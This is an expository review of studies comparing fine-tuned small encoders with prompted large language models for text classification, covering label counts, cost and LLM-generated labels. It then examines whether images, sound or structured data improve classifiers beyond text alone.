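*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2025) tested when small fine-tuned models match larger prompted ones, using eight models on eight English tasks. The researchers fine-tuned BERT base and RoBERTa base on training sets starting at one example per label. They prompted six general models, with and without examples: Flan-T5 base, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and GPT-4o-mini. They also fine-tuned Flan-T5, Mistral and Zephyr to write the label as text. Each BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuning run was repeated 100 times and most other runs 20 times, each with a new random split of the data.

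The table compares the best model of each kind. The first number in each cell is how many labelled examples the encoder needs for its average macro F1 to exceed the rival's. The number in brackets also accounts for variation between runs.

| Task | Labels | Against zero-shot prompting | Against few-shot prompting | Against a fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) | 20,000 (never) |
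| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 2 | 350 (500) | 375 (700) | 750 (1,750) |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 350 (700) | 500 (never) | 1,800 (never) |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) | 5,000 (7,500) |
| News topic (AG News) | 4 | 40 (60) | 300 (800) | 2,500 (never) |
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 30 (50) | 250 (600) | 200 (900) |
| Voice commands (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 (40) | 50 (never) | 40 (never) |
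| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 40 (40) | 50 (100) | 100 (500) |

Pecher and colleagues put the average at about 100 labels across all their models and tasks. The table is a tougher comparison for the encoders because each rival is the best of its kind. Against zero-shot prompting, the table's eight first numbers have a median of 195 and a mean of 680, with BoolQ raising the mean.

Tasks with two labels needed far more examples than the others, but the number of labels may not be the reason. A few words often reveal the topic of a news item or an encyclopedia entry, while the four two-label tasks depend more on how the parts of a sentence or passage relate to each other. Even after training on the full dataset, BERT did worse than most of the other approaches on BoolQ.

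The prompts probably mattered too. Pecher and colleagues tuned one prompt on Mistral and used it for every model. The prompt's published list of labels uses "Musing" for requests to play music and "Expression" for questions about abbreviations. Names like these lower a prompted model's score and let the encoder overtake it sooner, whereas "yes" and "no" are hard to misread.

The bracketed numbers come from a stricter test, in which the encoder's mean minus one standard deviation must exceed the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. Suppose a prompted model scores 84 ± 1 across runs and an encoder trained on 100 examples scores 85 ± 2. The encoder is ahead on average but fails the test, because 85 − 2 is 83 and 84 + 1 is 85. An encoder at 88 ± 1.5 would pass, but those three extra points can take several times as many labels because the encoder's learning curve is already flattening.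 If both scores vary normally and independently, a single run of an encoder that just meets the test beats a single run of the prompted model 84 to 92% of the time, compared with half the time when their means are equal.

Pecher and colleagues report that the stricter test raises the number of labels the encoder needs by 100 to 200% on average. The average rise in their table is only 61% against zero-shot prompting, because a fixed prompt without examples gives nearly the same score every time. Few-shot prompting scores varied the most, mainly because the examples were chosen at random, and on three tasks the encoder never passed the stricter test against few-shot prompting.

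### Newer prompted models move the point

None of those general models is large by current standards. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev is a decision model, which means it returns a probability for each option the user lists instead of writing text. TypeSafe, the vendor, doesn't disclose Jev's size. The trained models in the comparison were the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with QLoRA.

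| Task | Labels | Jev's macro F1, no training | Examples DeBERTa needs to overtake it | Examples Qwen needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 51% | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 75% | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 92% | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Assistant requests (HWU64) | 64 | 91% | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
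| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 98% | not clearly with all 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, barely |

On TREC the break-even point went from 30 examples to more than 1,000, although DeBERTa-v3-large is a stronger encoder than the two in the earlier study. The order of the tasks also reversed, with the most examples now going to the tasks with the most labels. (On the last two tasks every model chose among at most 22 related requests, which makes them easier than the full lists.)

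Both studies fit the explanation that the break-even point depends on how well the prompted model does without training and how many examples each label gets. Jev starts at 98% on CLINC150, where 100 training examples leave 50 of the 150 labels without an example and DeBERTa 76 points behind. On hate speech, Jev starts at 51%, so a few hundred examples are enough for a fine-tuned model to match it. The average break-even point of 100 labeled examples therefore applies to the prompted models available at the time, and it rises wherever newer models do better.

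Newer models help less where the labels follow unstated rules. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, using only a prompt, on 46 English test sets from recent papers. Jev matched the original paper's method on 12 sets, including five of the six with two labels, but on only four of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to a convention not stated in the label's name. In one hate speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote the supremacy of the author's own group.

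The paper then tests several methods with the same 500 training labels on 13 configurations, most of them chosen because Jev had done badly on them. A fine-tuned encoder closed a median 59% of the gap between Jev and the paper's method. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA closed 97%. An automatic search for better questions to put to Jev closed 72% without training the model. So with 500 labels, an encoder often matched a carefully prompted model, but not a large model trained on the same labels.

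With full training sets, the encoders still lead by a wide margin on some tasks. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) measured 95.0% on BANKING77 for DeBERTa-v3-large and 82.1% for both Jev and Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. Even a simple classifier on the outputs of a small frozen encoder reached 93.7%. On CLINC150, however, DeBERTa's 95.3% was not significantly better than Gemma's 94.2%.

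### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude on four old datasets

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) adds latency and cost to the comparison. It compares three encoders, trained on the full training sets of four well-known datasets, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered from prompts. The table shows RoBERTa and the two prompted models without examples in their prompts, with costs at January 2026 prices.

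| Dataset | Model | Macro F1 | Median delay | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | RoBERTa | 94.8% | 622 ms | $33 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 345 ms | $843 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 1,313 ms | $1,175 |
| SST-2 (film review phrases) | RoBERTa | 93.6% | 133 ms | $7 |
| | GPT-4o | 87.0% | 377 ms | $192 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8% | 1,394 ms | $327 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 94.6% | 189 ms | $10 |
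| | GPT-4o | 87.9% | 411 ms | $276 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 1,435 ms | $441 |
| DBpedia | RoBERTa | 99.3% | 206 ms | $11 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 406 ms | $463 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 1,128 ms | $752 |

GPT-4o costs 26 to 42 times as much per text as RoBERTa, and Claude costs 36 to 69 times as much. The encoders' advantage in speed is less consistent. They ran on two CPU cores, which process long texts slowly, and GPT-4o answered faster than RoBERTa on IMDB. Adding examples to the prompt raised Claude's score on SST-2 to 94.4%, level with the best encoder, but lowered its score on AG News and DBpedia.

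These datasets are old, the scores are high, and models had saturated SST-2 years earlier. The test sets, with 3,800 to 12,500 items, are large enough to detect gaps of one to three points but much less useful for explaining them.

On AG News, the encoders probably gain from learning the dataset's labeling conventions. The study's prompt includes a story about Apple opening a second shop in Japan, which is labeled science and technology, though a reader could reasonably choose business. On SST-2, the three parts of the data total 67,349 items, the size of the official training set, which contains many fragments cut from the same sentences. A random split puts overlapping fragments into training and test data, which helps only the encoders.

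On IMDB, the large prompted models may have the advantage. The reviews have been online for many years, so the training data for GPT-4o and Claude may include some of them with their ratings, and the prompt names the dataset. BERT and RoBERTa also accept only about 512 tokens, so they miss the end of long reviews. On DBpedia, the gap between Claude and the best encoder is about 40 of 7,000 items, few enough for label errors to matter.

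The results show that a small encoder is good enough on easy tasks with plenty of labels. They leave open whether it would outperform a large prompted model on a harder task or with only 300 labels, since the encoders here had 25,000 to 560,000.

### Labels written by a language model

A language model can label training data in place of people. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained Laya, an encoder of about 395 million parameters that reads the answer options along with the text. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote customer messages to fit given answers. The same model then read each message without seeing the intended answer, and they kept the message only if the model's answer matched the intended one.

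Laya scored 69.4% on 1,065 held-out messages before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its score to 74.3% with 143 training rows, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818. A classifier that only counts words and character sequences scored 52.6% with 143 rows and 85.9% with all of them, which reduced Laya's lead to one percentage point.

To test how much label error is tolerable, Khan and Misri deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. They replaced the correct label with either a random wrong option or the wrong option that Laya most often confused with it.

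| Errors in the training labels | Share of training labels right | Laya's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| Random | 91% | 86.7% |
| Random | 81% | 83.5% |
| Random | 61% | 78.1% |
| Always the most confusable option | 81% | 79.4% |

When random errors left only 81% or 61% of the training labels correct, Laya was more accurate than those labels, because random errors largely cancel out. When the errors always pointed to the same wrong option, Laya learned part of that pattern. According to the fitted learning curve, 2,818 rows with a fifth of the labels randomly wrong were about as useful as 1,100 clean rows, while those with confusable errors were about as useful as 455. These figures are rough because each noisy result comes from a single run.

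Qwen labelled the test messages as well as the training messages, so all the accuracies measure agreement with Qwen. An encoder that reproduced all of Qwen's labels, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. Screening also removed messages that Qwen labelled inconsistently, which were probably the hard ones. A model from another family gave the same label as Qwen on 96.5% of the test messages, but no person checked any of the labels.

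On real messages the errors would probably be more frequent and more systematic. Gemma scored 82% on BANKING77, so about 18% of its labels there would be wrong by the dataset's standard, and mistaking "failed top-up" for "reverted top-up" is an error between easily confused classes. If Khan and Misri's result held there, several thousand labels from such a model would be only as useful as about 500 careful human ones.

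### Paying once or paying for every text

An encoder costs money at the start, for labels and training, and a prompted model costs money with every text. The encoder becomes cheaper after this many texts:

texts = (cost of labels + cost of training) / (cost per prompt − cost per encoder run)

On AG News, RoBERTa costs $266 less per million texts than GPT-4o, but Valdes Gonzalez leaves labelling and training out of the cost. A human label might cost $1, and the computation for training might plausibly cost $1 too, because training RoBERTa on all 120,000 examples took ten minutes on one graphics card.

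| Training labels | Cost at the start | Texts needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 from people (Pecher and colleagues' break-even point) | $41 | 154,000 |
| 500 from people | $501 | 1.9 million |
| 120,000 from people (the full training set) | $120,001 | 451 million |
| 2,818 from GPT-4o | $1.78 | 6,700 |

A company with 10,000 texts a day would recover the cost of 500 human labels in about six months. It would recover the cost of GPT-4o labels within a day, but about 12% of them would be wrong by the dataset's standard. Jev's median price in Šuppa and Kopčan's study was $50 per million texts. At that price, the encoder saves only about $40 per million, and the company would need more than three years to recover the cost of the human labels. These estimates exclude the time people spend building and maintaining the classifier.

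Mistakes cost money as well. On IMDB, GPT-4o makes about 12,700 fewer errors per million texts than RoBERTa and costs $810 more, or about six cents for each error avoided. If a wrong label costs the company more than that, GPT-4o is the cheaper choice. Valdes Gonzalez ranks the models by F1 divided by cost, with a penalty for delay, which puts the smallest encoder, DistilBERT, first on every dataset. This formula gives accuracy so little weight that DistilBERT would rank above GPT-4o on IMDB even if DistilBERT's F1 were 2%.

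### New categories, few labels and unfamiliar texts

Users can add a category to a prompt immediately, but they must retrain a classifier that has a fixed output layer. In *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, Maheshwari and Raina (2026) built an encoder that reads the labels as input, so users can change the labels at any time. After training on four other news collections, it scored 63.2% on AG News, a label set it had not seen. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 32.1% when prompted and 68.7% after LoRA training on the same four collections. All three scores are below GPT-4o's 87.9% from a prompt and far below RoBERTa's 94.6% after training on AG News itself.

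A fixed classifier's confidence can help detect texts that fit none of its categories. Rafe and Das mixed requests that fit one of CLINC150's 150 labels with requests that fit none. Given one of each, DeBERTa assigned higher confidence to the request that fit a label 98.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for Jev. A bank could send low-confidence messages to its staff and use their decisions as training labels for a new category.

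When labels are scarce, fine-tuning a somewhat larger model is often better than fine-tuning an encoder. In Iqbal and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Jev on hate speech and financial sentiment with 100 examples. Published label counts can also be too low, because researchers need more labels to choose between versions of a model. Šuppa and Kopčan's study used 376 to 1,000 labels for this purpose, in addition to its 500.

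Changes in how often each category occurs seem to do less harm. Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test sets to simulate events such as a wave of complaints after a service failure. Moderate shifts made the models' probabilities only slightly less reliable, and on average the loss was at most one point larger for Jev than for DeBERTa.

Texts from another source are a bigger problem. Rafe and Das tested decider-2b, an open decision model trained on social media posts whose emotion labels came from their hashtags. On new posts from the same collection, it scored 80.3% and Jev scored 50.4%. On Reddit comments that people had labelled with the same six emotions, they scored 61.8% and 60.4%, which is not a significant difference. Khan and Misri likewise treat their row counts as lower bounds for real messages, because their training and test texts came from one generator.

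## Do images, sound or other data help where text has levelled off?

If a text classifier has levelled off because the texts lack facts needed to determine the label, a photograph, recording or database record may supply those facts. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that accepts more than one is multimodal.

### How much a second input can add

Write X for the text, Z for the second input and Y for the label. What X and Z together reveal about the label has two parts:

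I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X)

I(Z;Y|X) measures how much information the non-text data Z adds about the label Y once the text X is known. It is never negative, because extra evidence cannot make the label more uncertain on average, and it is zero if Z adds nothing.

Suppose a task has two labels and, for every text, one label has a 70% chance of being correct and the other 30%. A classifier that sees only the text can then reach at most 70% accuracy on average. The table shows what three kinds of image would add.

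| Image | Information added | Ceiling with text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the text | 0 bits | 70% |
| Settles the label in a random half of cases | 0.44 bits | 85% |
| Moves the 70% chance to 80% in half the cases and to 60% in the rest | 0.03 bits | 70% |

The image in the last row changes the probabilities of the labels but never which label is more probable, so the best classifier gives the same answers with or without it. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two labels, the accuracy ceiling rises only if the added input changes the best answer for some cases. An image that only shifts the probabilities can still help a company decide which cases to pass to a person.

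Combining two inputs can also allow higher accuracy than the better one alone. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, one measurement allows at most 80% accuracy and another at most 90%. If both are normally distributed and independent within each class, using them together allows up to 93.7%.

Researchers can measure how much information a second input adds by comparing a model's loss with and without it. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) includes a proof that, for the best possible model, adding an input Z to the text X lowers the average cross-entropy loss by I(Z;Y|X), the information Z gives about the label Y beyond what X already gives. Real models fall short of this, so an unchanged score can mean that Z contains nothing new or that the model fails to use it.

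Chowdhury and colleagues estimated ceilings for three American health datasets from the probabilities that well-tuned classifiers produced. The table gives the ceilings as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Prediction | One input | Another input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission (99,343 stays) | Administrative data, 57.5% | Clinical data, 59.6% | 62.1% |
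| Diabetes (telephone survey of 253,680 people) | Own view of health, 69.2% | Recalled diagnoses and weight, 71.7% | 74.1% |
| Diabetes by blood test (10,219 people) | Questionnaire, 71.1% | Measurements other than blood sugar, 71.5% | 76.2% |

Body measurements were no better than a questionnaire for predicting the blood test, but combining the two gained almost five points. Part of that gain may come from the method, which scored 53.1% on this dataset with shuffled labels, when chance would give 50%. On the telephone survey, the method scored only 0.5 points above chance with shuffled labels, so the 2.5-point gain there is more reliable.

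### Text and images on the same cases

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented in-context learning for multimodal large language models in disease classification*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify which of five cancers a patient had from tissue slides, written reports or both. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 social media posts with images and asked the people who posted them which of six emotions each post expressed. They fine-tuned CLIP, a small model for images and text, and prompted Qwen3-VL-8B. *NepOOC-M* (2026) covers detecting Nepali and English captions that misrepresent their photographs.

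| Task | Score | Text alone | Image alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type, prompted Qwen | Accuracy | 77.6% | 17.0% | 78.5% |
| Emotion, fine-tuned CLIP | Macro F1 | 50% | 30% | 51% |
| Emotion, prompted Qwen | Macro F1 | 47% | 30% | 49% |
| Misleading captions, fine-tuned encoders | Macro F1 | 94.0% | 33–50% | 93.3% |

On the cancer task, the model scored 17% with slides alone, while always answering "breast cancer" would score 35%. Pathologists diagnose cancers from such slides, so the low score probably reflects the model's limits more than a lack of information in the slides. The reports usually describe what a pathologist saw, which leaves the slides little to add. Adding them raised the score by 0.9 points, or about 23 of 2,585 cases. The model chose its answers with some randomness, so another run could give a different gain.

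Adding similar solved cases to the prompt raised accuracy to 83.7%, a larger gain than the slides gave. The cases probably also showed the model the label names. Without them, macro F1 was only 0.12, which is impossible for five classes at 79% accuracy unless the average included labels the model had made up.

The images in the emotion study contain some information, since 30% is well above the 17% expected from guessing. But CLIP did about as well with a random image beside the text (50%) as with the right one (51%). Human readers who saw the whole post did no better, and their majority vote scored 48% against the authors' own labels.

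The posts lacked an account of what had happened. When Bagdon and colleagues replaced each post's text with its author's description of the event behind it, CLIP's score rose to 60%, and adding the image did not raise it further. They removed the target emotion words from the descriptions, though other wording may still have hinted at the emotion. For this task, more text about the event would be a useful second input.

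Images matter much more for detecting misinformation. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three classifiers and three ways of joining the inputs on each of three benchmarks. Across these 675 set-ups, removing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 5.8 points, and removing the image lowered it by 16.9. The gap was widest on MiRAGeNews, a set of AI-generated news, where the losses were 8.5 and 26.6 points. Generated images can contain visible traces of how they were made, which a caption does not reveal. The experiments also favoured images somewhat, because the text encoders read at most 64 tokens and one benchmark consists of whole articles with images.

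### Sound in the detection of cognitive impairment

Dementia should be a good test of whether sound helps, because patients often speak less fluently and struggle to find words. *LLMCARE* (Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 237 people describing a standard drawing, the Cookie Theft picture. Specialists had diagnosed each person as impaired or healthy. The researchers trained on 116 people, chose settings on 50 and tested on 71, of whom 35 were impaired.

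Text models received automatic transcripts that kept hesitations, repetitions and broken-off words. Three multimodal models could also use the recordings. The table shows F1 on the test set.

| Model | Input | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Text | 68.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Text | 72.9% | 80.4% |
| MedAlpaca, 7 billion | Text | 47.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 73.1% | 75.3% |
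| Ministral, 8 billion | Text | 66.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | Sound and text | 67.6% | not possible |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni | Sound and text | 67.3% | 49.3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Sound and text | 40.6% | 71.6% |

The best fine-tuned text model was almost ten points ahead of the best model with sound. BERT, a far smaller model, reached 82.8% from the transcripts with only its last layer fine-tuned. But the test set had only 71 people, so a score of 81% has a margin of error of about nine points, and the lead over Phi-4 amounts to about seven people.

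Qwen 2.5-Omni's fall from 67% to 49% may not be a loss of skill, because calling everyone impaired would already give an F1 of 66%. The prompted score, 67.31%, is the F1 of a model that finds all 35 patients but also calls 34 of the 36 healthy people impaired. The fine-tuned score, 49.3%, equals the accuracy, not the F1, of calling everyone impaired. The model probably gave nearly everyone the same answer both times, and the two scores may come from different formulas.

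The researchers repeated the comparison on 205 other people, 99 with mild impairment and the rest healthy, using a test set of 41. The fine-tuned text models scored between 64.5% and 68.2%. Phi-4 with sound scored 65.57% in every run. A model that labelled everyone impaired would get exactly that score if 20 of the 41 had the condition, which is about the number expected from the proportion in the whole group.

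Zolnour and colleagues conclude that current models for sound and text are not yet suited to finding signs of impairment in speech. Their results don't show whether the recordings contain anything useful beyond the transcripts, which already included the hesitations. Testing this would require running the same multimodal models on transcripts alone and on sound alone. The closest comparison is for GPT-4o, which scored 73.1% from text and 67.6% with sound, a difference of about four people. The researchers also mention earlier systems that combined specialised sound models with text and scored 82 to 87%, compared with 75 to 84% for transcripts alone, so sound may help a little with a better encoder.

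An older study on a related set of the same recordings, *Exploring Deep Transfer Learning Techniques for Alzheimer's Dementia Detection* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2021), found almost no gain from combining sound with text. The researchers fine-tuned small pre-trained models on data from 108 people and tested them on 48 others. The best text model was 82.1% accurate, the best sound model 66.2% and the best combination 82.9%. Each figure is an average over five training runs, so the combination got only two more of the 240 predictions right than the text model did.

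### Text beside structured data

Adding text to other data can also raise the score. *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* (Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs, 2024) uses 20,172 profiles from Crunchbase, an online database of companies, to predict whether a startup will later go public, be bought or raise more money. The profiles contain structured facts, such as the company's age, sector, number of founders and past funding, and the company's short description of itself.

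BERT turned each description into a list of numbers, which a classifier received together with the structured facts. Adding the descriptions raised balanced accuracy from 72.0% with the structured facts alone to 74.3%, a statistically significant gain that removes about 8% of the errors. The descriptions explain the business model and the market, which the structured fields leave out.

Maarouf and colleagues estimate that the descriptions would raise an investor's return by 41 percentage points. A two-point gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money if it changes large decisions.

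An input that improves a classifier's performance a lot also reduces it more when that input is missing. *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* (2023) links the loss to the information that only the missing input carried. A bank that uses transaction records to help classify customers' messages would therefore need a classifier that also works well from the message alone, in case the records are unavailable.

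### Why models fail to use a helpful input

A model trained on several inputs can learn to rely almost entirely on one. In NepOOC-M, each photograph appears with both a true and a misleading caption, so the label cannot be determined from the image alone. The task is meant to require comparing the caption with the photograph, but a text model scored 94% without seeing the photograph, presumably because the misleading captions differ in style or subject. Tests with swapped or black images showed that a model trained on both inputs did not depend on the image. Once a model can predict most of the training labels from the text, further training does little to make it learn from other inputs.

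Benchmarks with questions that don't need the image hide this problem. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only model answered 55.3% of questions about chest X-rays correctly. Three multimodal models scored higher, between 58.2% and 68.8%, but two others scored 47.9% and 46.6%. The model that scored 46.6% has 119 billion parameters, so size didn't make up for poor use of the images. The X-rays did contain useful information, since an image-only model scored 72.2% on questions about whether a particular finding was present, compared with 57.5% for the text-only model.

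Models use the image when the questions require it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on questions written to control for clues in the phrasing. Their average gains from seeing the image ranged from 16 to 45 points.

The encoder that turns an image or recording into numbers also limits what the model can use, because later layers cannot recover details it discards. In Sharma and Patil's comparison, changing the image encoder moved average precision by about 7.5 points within a benchmark, while changing the text encoder moved it by 2. Zhu and colleagues' main sound model, YAMNet, reached 66.2% with pre-training on labelled YouTube sound clips and 53.8% without it. A weak result for sound may therefore reflect the encoder rather than the recordings.

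A model with a good encoder may still combine its inputs poorly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) presented passages either as plain text or as images of the text. The models could copy out the text in the images almost perfectly, but they used it differently from the same passages in plain text, so the problem must arise after they have read it.

With few examples, a model also struggles to learn how to combine inputs. Developers can pre-train a text encoder on billions of words, but Zolnour and colleagues had only 116 diagnosed people with recordings to train on. A model needs many such examples to learn when a pause or a tone of voice should outweigh the words. Adding an input also gives the model more ways to fit chance patterns in a small training set.

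### Shortcuts through a single image

Models also take shortcuts when they receive several images. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks with multi-image questions. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of them, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%.

They measured the shortcut by turning some or all of the images grey and comparing three accuracies:

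recovery = (one image − no images) / (all images − no images)

If a model scores 40% with no images, 63% with one and 70% with all the images, one image provides 77% of the gain from using them all. Across 23 open models, the median share was 78% on questions that the researchers had removed because they didn't need several images, and 18% on the questions they kept.

Models used the shortcut even where it couldn't work. On questions that need several images, 75 to 85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model gave when it saw only one of the images. Picking a wrong option at random would produce a match in 46 to 53% of cases.

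Common training methods also reward the shortcut, because a correct answer gets the same reward however the model reached it. Cho and colleagues changed the training to give more credit to the words in an answer that the model finds more probable when it sees all the images than when it sees any single one. This raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 6.0 points on questions that need several images. Better training could therefore extract more information from the same images.

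### How text ability carries over to images

Most multimodal models start from a language model, so progress on text might also improve classification of images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, connected the same image encoder to 34 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and trained them all in the same way. They summarised each language model's results on 40 text benchmarks in a single score S, and then fitted this formula to its average accuracy P on 35 image benchmarks:

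P = A × S + (B₀ − Bₘ × S) × ln D + P₀

D is the amount of image and text training data, in billions of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Among models with up to about 8 billion parameters, S ranged from −0.37 to 0.34. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, A is 0.212, so the difference between the lowest and highest S corresponds to about 15 points of accuracy.

More image data helps much less. Doubling it adds about 1.1 points for a base model with S = 0 and 0.8 points for one with S = 0.6, because stronger language models gain less from each extra token. This gain shrinks faster for instruction-tuned models as S rises. Base models therefore tend to do better with a lot of image data, although instruction-tuned ones can be ahead with little.

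The formula predicted the starting accuracy of two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model to within 0.7 and 1.9 points, although the fit used much smaller models. Within this range, accuracy rises almost linearly with S, with no plateau. But S grows only with the logarithm of the computation used for the language model, so each further gain of the same size on image tasks requires multiplying that computation by the same factor.

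Text abilities differ in how closely they are linked to image scores. In the fit, matching brackets, science knowledge and WiC (a SuperGLUE task about word meanings) had positive weights, while evaluating true-or-false expressions and MultiRC (a SuperGLUE reading test) had negative weights. Li and colleagues suggest that some developers tune their models to the format of particular text tests, which raises those scores without improving the model more broadly.

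The individual weights are less reliable than the overall formula. When the researchers refitted the formula six times, leaving out some benchmarks or model families, 25 of the 40 weights were consistently positive, six were consistently negative and nine were unstable. Word sorting had a negative weight in the main fit but a positive one in five of the six refits. Scores on many of the benchmarks rise and fall together, so a negative weight doesn't mean that improving that ability makes a model worse with images.

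Doubling the image data adds about 1.8 points on reading documents and charts, but only 0.5 on tests of whether the model describes images faithfully and follows instructions. Few of the benchmarks are strictly classification tasks, and none compares the same cases with and without text. The study therefore shows how a better language model improves the use of images, but not how much images add to a text classifier that has levelled off.

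Li and colleagues used the same image encoder throughout, with about 400 million parameters. They expect the gains from a larger encoder to level off predictably, but they didn't test this. In Sharma and Patil's experiments on misinformation, the choice of image encoder had a larger effect than any other part of the system.
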